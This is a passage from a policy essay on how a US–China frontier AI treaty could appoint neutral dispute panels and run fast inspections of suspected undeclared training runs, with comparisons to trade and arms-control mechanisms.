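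Some AI companies have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their own staff, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. That should produce much better evidence than an inspector could get from power meters. But the article raises the question of who evaluates the evaluators, and notes that auditors still lack a globally recognised benchmark. An evaluator inside the company may also depend on it for continued access. For a treaty, it would matter a great deal whether the company could end that access once the evaluator's findings became inconvenient.

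### Other proposals

A 2025 paper by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would make technical agencies the judges. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would strictly oversee models above a compute threshold and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would bring experts into the decision, but the institutes belong to governments. If country A's institute wanted to pause a model in country B and B's institute did not, the result would depend on the network's voting rule and on whether B's institute could vote.

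Treaty-Following AI, an idea from Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, would move some of the judging into the AI systems. States would agree to deploy AI agents that refuse instructions that would break a treaty. If this worked, it would prevent some breaches, which is better than ruling on them months later. But each state would need to check that the others' agents behaved this way, and states might train their agents to read an unclear clause differently. A person or a panel would then need to decide which reading was right.

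Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed a "global standards body" in the summer of 2026. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs essay), Trager (2026) also proposes an international standards organisation, partly modelled on the boards that govern global finance. He sees little hope for now that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty on the pace of AI development.

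Financial standard-setters generally leave national regulators to apply their standards. A similar body for AI could define good practice for a panel. Governments could probably create such a body much sooner than a court, but each government would still judge whether its own companies complied.

More than 30 countries now support a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, on keeping AI under human control. Reports differ on how far it goes. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes a proposal for independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. According to Regroup Playbook, the declaration only urges countries to explore whether they need a new institution. The Indian Express reported that the United States, China and India had not signed.

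### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has an international panel on AI, but its job is not to judge compliance. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes it as 40 researchers from across disciplines and regions. The panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

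The UN sought members through an open call instead of having each government appoint one. The call drew more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. Members serve for three years as individuals, not as delegates.

The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. China and Russia voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia.

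The United States' objection did not delay the panel, because the country had no seat to leave empty and no veto over the list of members. But it also had little to lose, since the panel's researchers summarise the science on civilian AI and do not tell governments what to do. They have no inspectors, and one country could not bring them a complaint about another's data centre.

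## Which appointment rules would work for a frontier AI agreement?

The best appointment rules from trade would give A its panel even if B refused to cooperate. But six weeks is quick for forming a trade panel, and A may not be able to wait that long. The panelists would also need to see military and commercial secrets, and few people who understand the evidence are independent of AI companies and governments. If A and B are the United States and China, no other country is strong enough to pressure them.

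### How AI disputes differ from trade disputes

The research group Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to stop lengthening at around nine months, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. The WTO's time limits also total nine months, so even if A complained on the day B's run began, the ruling might arrive only as B finished its model. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers almost the same case, an undeclared run under an agreement between the United States and China. He argues that detecting a run provides "information, not a warning" if the developer has already trained and copied the model.

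Secrecy is a problem for both sides. Daley explains that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training. These could also reveal how quickly B can mobilise computing power and which sites do national security work. A may not want to explain how its analysts found the data centre. Paul Triolo, an analyst cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks that even the planned US–China incident channel will last only if it protects sensitive information.

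Technology may help a panel check compliance without seeing confidential information. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that includes a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run computations without exposing the underlying data. A panel could then ask whether any job had exceeded the limit and get a yes or no without seeing B's code. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, Dong also writes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its data.

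Independent experts will be hard to find. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A panelist who hopes for such a job has a reason not to offend the companies that offer them. Governments employ few experts. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) puts the annual budget of the main US agency for testing AI at only $15 million. China has no equivalent agency and divides the work among several ministries and regulators.

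The other difference is that two countries make the most powerful models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. When the United States blocked Brazil's panel in 1988, more than 60 governments objected and the United States gave way. A treaty between two states has no other members to object. Rivals also usually prefer to check each other directly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

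Even in trade, the United States and China avoided neutral judges in their "Phase One" deal, signed in January 2020. Its disputes chapter, quoted in IELP Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), sent complaints to an office of the accused government. If talks failed, the complainant could impose tariffs or other remedies. According to the American Action Forum, a US think tank, the accused government could leave the agreement if it thought the remedies were in bad faith.

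### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration that no government or draft treaty has proposed, and other numbers might work just as well. It assumes a treaty between only A and B, a three-member panel, and a standing group of inspectors from other countries.

Before the limit on training takes effect, each government lists four people who could fill its own seat. If a government lists nobody within 60 days, an outside appointing authority lists four people for it. The authority also proposes 15 possible chairs from third countries. Both governments can investigate these 15 as thoroughly as they like, but each can strike only three. At least nine remain, and the authority puts nine on the roster. If the chairs instead needed a security clearance from B, B could block every panel by clearing nobody. Everyone on the roster stays until a successor takes over.

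When a dispute begins, each government can strike two of the nine names on the list of chairs. A random draw then puts the remaining names in order, and the first person who is available serves. Drawing an order is better than drawing a single name because people can drop out. Three of the 15 people chosen by lot for the five USMCA labour panels on the Trade Agreements Secretariat's list resigned. People on the AI roster would therefore receive a retainer and take turns being on call.

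Inspectors go to the site while the panel is forming.

| Days after the complaint | Panel | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A names its panelist in the complaint | B receives 12 hours' notice and must preserve its records |
| 1 | | Inspectors arrive in B |
| 2 | B must name its panelist, and both sides must make their strikes | |
| 3 | | Inspectors are at the edge of the site |
| 4 | The appointing authority draws the chair and fills B's seat if it is empty | |
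| 6 | If the authority has not acted, a reserve authority has done so | Inspectors are inside |
| 9 | | Inspectors leave |
| 13 | | The panel receives a preliminary report |
| 15 | The panel decides whether to restrict the data centre for now | |
| 30 | The panel rules | |

Apart from the duty to preserve records, the inspection column follows the outer time limits in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Under the annex, the inspected state must take inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them in within 108 hours. The inspectors can stay for up to 84 hours, and their preliminary report is due within 72 hours of their return. No inspector may be a citizen of the requesting state or the inspected state.

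An AI treaty could copy these time limits but not the rules on secrecy. The annex lets the inspected state cover up computers and log them off. That may not hinder inspectors much at a chemical plant, but in a data centre the computers hold the evidence. Inspectors would need to run agreed checks on B's logs, perhaps without taking copies away. The annex also requires the inspected state to start recording, within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, which vehicles leave the site. In an AI dispute, B would need to save its computing logs and record large transfers of data.

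Suppose A complains in the tenth week of the suspected run and B says nothing. On day 4 the authority draws lots to pick one of B's four people for B's seat and to set the order of the candidates for chair. The first candidate is ill, so the second, a retired Kenyan judge, chairs the panel. If B tells all four of its people to refuse, the next available person on the list of chairs takes B's seat. The inspectors get in on day 6 and find that the power records look more like training than customer traffic, but six weeks of logs are missing.

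On day 15 the panel still does not know whether B has broken the treaty. B says the chips are serving customers. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a service can run on smaller, separate groups. The panel could therefore let the service continue but order B to cut the links between groups of chips while inspectors watch. If B has told the truth, this should not disrupt the service much. The panel would then have two more weeks to question B's engineers and decide what the missing logs mean.

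Whether this is fast enough depends on the length of the run. A 14-week run would have four weeks left when A complained, so the temporary order would come in time but the ruling would be two days late. Both would be too late for a 12-week run. A nine-month run would have more than six months left when A complained, so both would come in time.

Thirty days may also be optimistic. The United States asked for the first labour panel under the USMCA's "rapid response" procedure on 22 August 2023. The panel's decision was dated about eight months later, on 26 April 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision*. In May 2026 the Trade Agreements Secretariat still listed four panels from 2024 as active, one of them more than two years after the request. The governments may have had reasons to let these cases wait, but the delays show that a procedure designed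 to be fast can still be slow.

### Six ways to obstruct

The next table compares how three arrangements would handle six moves by B: this design, reverse selection under the USMCA's default rules applied to a treaty between two states, and a commission of the two governments like the one that served the ABM Treaty.

| B's move | Illustrative design | Reverse selection | Two-state commission |
|---|---|---|---|
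| Naming nobody | The authority fills B's seat by day 4, or the reserve does by day 6 | A can fill B's seat, but only with one of A's own citizens | No meeting and no finding |
| Letting the roster lapse | Members stay until successors take over, and the authority fills gaps | A can list citizens of B, who would probably be exiles or critics | No roster to lapse |
| Stacking the roster | B chooses only the four names for its own seat | A may have to choose among B's loyalists | B already chooses its whole delegation |
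| Skipping the draw | The authority holds it without B | A chooses from the roster | No draw to skip |
| Challenging every name | B has two strikes, and the panel keeps working while the authority considers any claim of bias | B can reject outsiders but not people on the roster | B can reject every proposed finding |
| Quitting midway | The panel can finish, but B may shut out the inspectors | The panel can finish, but B may press its own citizen, whom A appointed, to resign | The process ends |

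The commission appears to hold up in three rows of the table only because it has nothing there for a government to obstruct. It might still be the most useful of the three options when both governments want to clear up a misunderstanding, as the Americans and Soviets did over the missile silo shelters. Reverse selection works even when a government doesn't respond, but B can easily call the resulting panel hostile.

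The list of chairs is a weak point in the illustrative design. Suppose four of the nine candidates lean towards B and the other five are neutral. A strikes two of the four, and B strikes two neutrals. Two of the remaining five lean towards B, so the strikes have only reduced B's chance of a friendly chair from 44% to 40%. Late strikes work much better when only a couple of candidates lean towards each side. A should therefore worry most about who proposes the 15 names, and use its first three strikes carefully.

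No appointment rule can do much about a government that quits. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. He wants members to be able to respond before a country outside the agreement can catch up. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements. It also protects the panel better than it protects the limit. B would stay in the treaty for three months after the panel's ruling, but by then the suspected run would have lasted about 27 weeks, so B might finish its model while still a member, in open breach of the treaty.

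B could also stay in the treaty and turn the inspectors away at the airport. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, or as grounds to presume that the state has broken the main rule. A breach of procedure would be easy to judge because the panel would not need computing records to find on day 15 that B had shut out the inspectors.

### Could Americans and Chinese rule against their own governments?

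Americans on USMCA panels have found against the United States, but those disputes were about solar panels and cars. An American who found that a US laboratory had secretly broken an AI limit would be accused of helping China, and might lose a security clearance or a career in government. The courts would give that person some protection, but the United States has punished international judges over security cases. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court, including a Ugandan and a Peruvian who had authorised an investigation that covered American forces in Afghanistan.

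A Chinese citizen who lives in China would run a greater risk. In 2018 Chinese authorities detained Meng Hongwei on a visit home while he was president of Interpol, and a court later jailed him for bribery. There is no public evidence that his work at Interpol caused the arrest, but the post did not protect him. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, calls true regulatory independence in China unrealistic. It also says the International Atomic Energy Agency sets a useful precedent by inspecting Chinese civil nuclear sites alongside Chinese agencies. Those inspections show that China can accept foreigners checking its facilities, but they are not evidence that a Chinese panelist could vote against Beijing.

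A treaty between the two countries should therefore avoid reverse selection and assume that each side's panelist will vote for its own government. On a panel of three, the chair would then decide a dispute between superpowers, and both would have strong reason to threaten or bribe that person. A panel of five, with three members from third countries, would spread that pressure across three people. But the treaty would then need three independent people at a few days' notice, and the illustrative roster might have only five names left after four strikes.

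### Which countries and authorities might both accept?

The UN would struggle to serve as the appointing authority. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) identifies the role of the UN and similar bodies as a point of disagreement between the US and Chinese governments. The United States would also be unlikely to trust WAICO, the AI organisation in Shanghai, to make appointments.

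The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration is a better candidate. China accepted that office as a reserve appointing authority in RCEP, the Asian and Pacific trade agreement, and the United States accepted its help in setting up the claims tribunal with Iran. China may object because the same organisation provided the secretariat for the South China Sea case. The WTO's Director-General could be the reserve, if they agree in advance to make appointments outside the WTO. An appointer from a country allied with either side should pass the power to the reserve, to avoid a repeat of China's complaint about a Japanese appointer.

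Chairs could come from Switzerland, Singapore or other countries that have no military alliance with the US or China. Geneva hosted US–China talks on AI in 2024 and on tariffs in 2025, though accepting a country as a host is much easier than accepting its citizens as judges. Excluding allies would exclude a lot of expertise. Britain, for example, would be ruled out because it is in NATO, yet its AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, about six times that of its American counterpart. It would make sense to choose chairs mainly for their neutrality and legal skill, and leave most of the technical work to the inspectors. A few specialists may be able to work with both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sets out three ways to check claims about AI, but concludes that arrangements both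 countries can accept will need more research and testing.

None of this is close to happening. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of the dialogue can't reasonably be expected to produce even agreed red lines. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the September summit's results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. In November, Bessent was still describing the incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

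The US and China already disagree about accusations that nobody can judge. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. As a modest first step, the two governments could agree on a few experts from third countries to examine conflicting accounts of an incident and give a private opinion. The opinion would not be binding, but choosing the experts would show whether the two sides can agree on any names.

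### What changes with more than two states?

An agreement with many members would have many more neutral people to choose from, and the members could elect the chairs instead of leaving the list to an outsider. They could require separate majorities among states with large AI industries and among the rest, as the Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch did for its decisions, so that neither group could impose its own candidates. But each group could block an election, so sitting chairs would still have to stay until their successors took over.

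Neutral inspectors would also be less unusual in a multilateral agreement. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, multilateral agreements used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. Several states could complain together, which would make it harder for B to present the case as a rival's attack.

Governments may be reluctant to accuse a powerful country or its friends. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have not requested formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. The same trigger could start the time limit for appointing a panel. There would then be no complainant to name a panelist or present the case, so the treaty would need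 to give these roles to someone else, perhaps the head of the inspectorate.

A real agreement would also need more member states for practical reasons. Daley points out that it would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. If a company from B trained a model in a data centre in C, B and C might each say the other was responsible. The panel could bring both into the case only if C had signed the treaty.

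### Objections

Great powers may ignore rulings they dislike, as China did with the South China Sea award. Finke assumes that, unless states gain the technical means to shut down each other's AI development, the main consequence of breaking an agreement will be damage to their reputation. A finding by a Kenyan judge and a team of neutral inspectors should damage B's reputation more than an accusation from A, especially among countries that supply B with chips or buy its AI services. The ruling could also release A from its own limit without putting A in breach of the treaty. Still, if B believes the model will give it a lasting lead, it may accept the damage to its reputation. Daley similarly argues that the leading country has little reason to accept monitoring at all if a lead in AI turns out to be decisive.

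The objection that a guaranteed panel would stop governments from signing is harder to answer. The United States and China would not accept neutral judges for the Phase One deal, even though the worst outcome was a tariff. Finke expects states to care less about their sovereignty if they come to see AI as a severe danger, and notes that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have refused. If that does not happen, negotiators could offer a weaker panel. It could decide only whether a particular data centre had exceeded the limit, and leave the response to governments. Alternatively, its opinion could be advisory, with A free to suspend its own limit on day 30 whether or not the panel had reported. B would then gain nothing by blocking the panel, but A could make a false accusation to escape the limit itself.

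Other critics expect better verification to leave a panel with little to do. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could put inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to work logs, internal messages and records of computer use. It argues that this would expose few additional secrets, because states can already steal most of what the companies know. If both governments accepted such inspectors, the logs in B's data centre would probably not have gone missing.

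Even then, the American and Chinese inspectors might read the same log differently, and someone would have to decide between them. Automated checks are not ready to replace inspectors. Baker and colleagues warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably evade checks built into chips or attached to them. Governments also make a political choice about how much doubt to tolerate. Daley recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Good verification should reduce the number of disputes, but evidence may not be able to settle those that remain.

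Finally, a panel that works this fast will sometimes be wrong. The treaty can limit the damage by requiring less proof for a temporary order than for a final ruling. Suppose that restricting an honest B for two weeks does 1 unit of harm, and letting a dishonest B finish its model does 5. If *p* is the probability that B is training, the order is worthwhile when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 17%. A wrong final ruling could destroy the treaty, so suppose it does 15 units of harm, while missing a real breach still does 5. The panel should then find against B only if *p* is above 75%. These numbers are invented, and A and B would argue over the real ones, but they would do so before either had been accused.

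A temporary order should also expire on day 30 unless the panel renews it, so that a slow panel cannot shut down an honest company indefinitely. If new evidence appears within, say, 90 days of the ruling, either side could ask three different people from the roster to review the case. B could use that right to prolong the dispute, so the first ruling should stand during the review.
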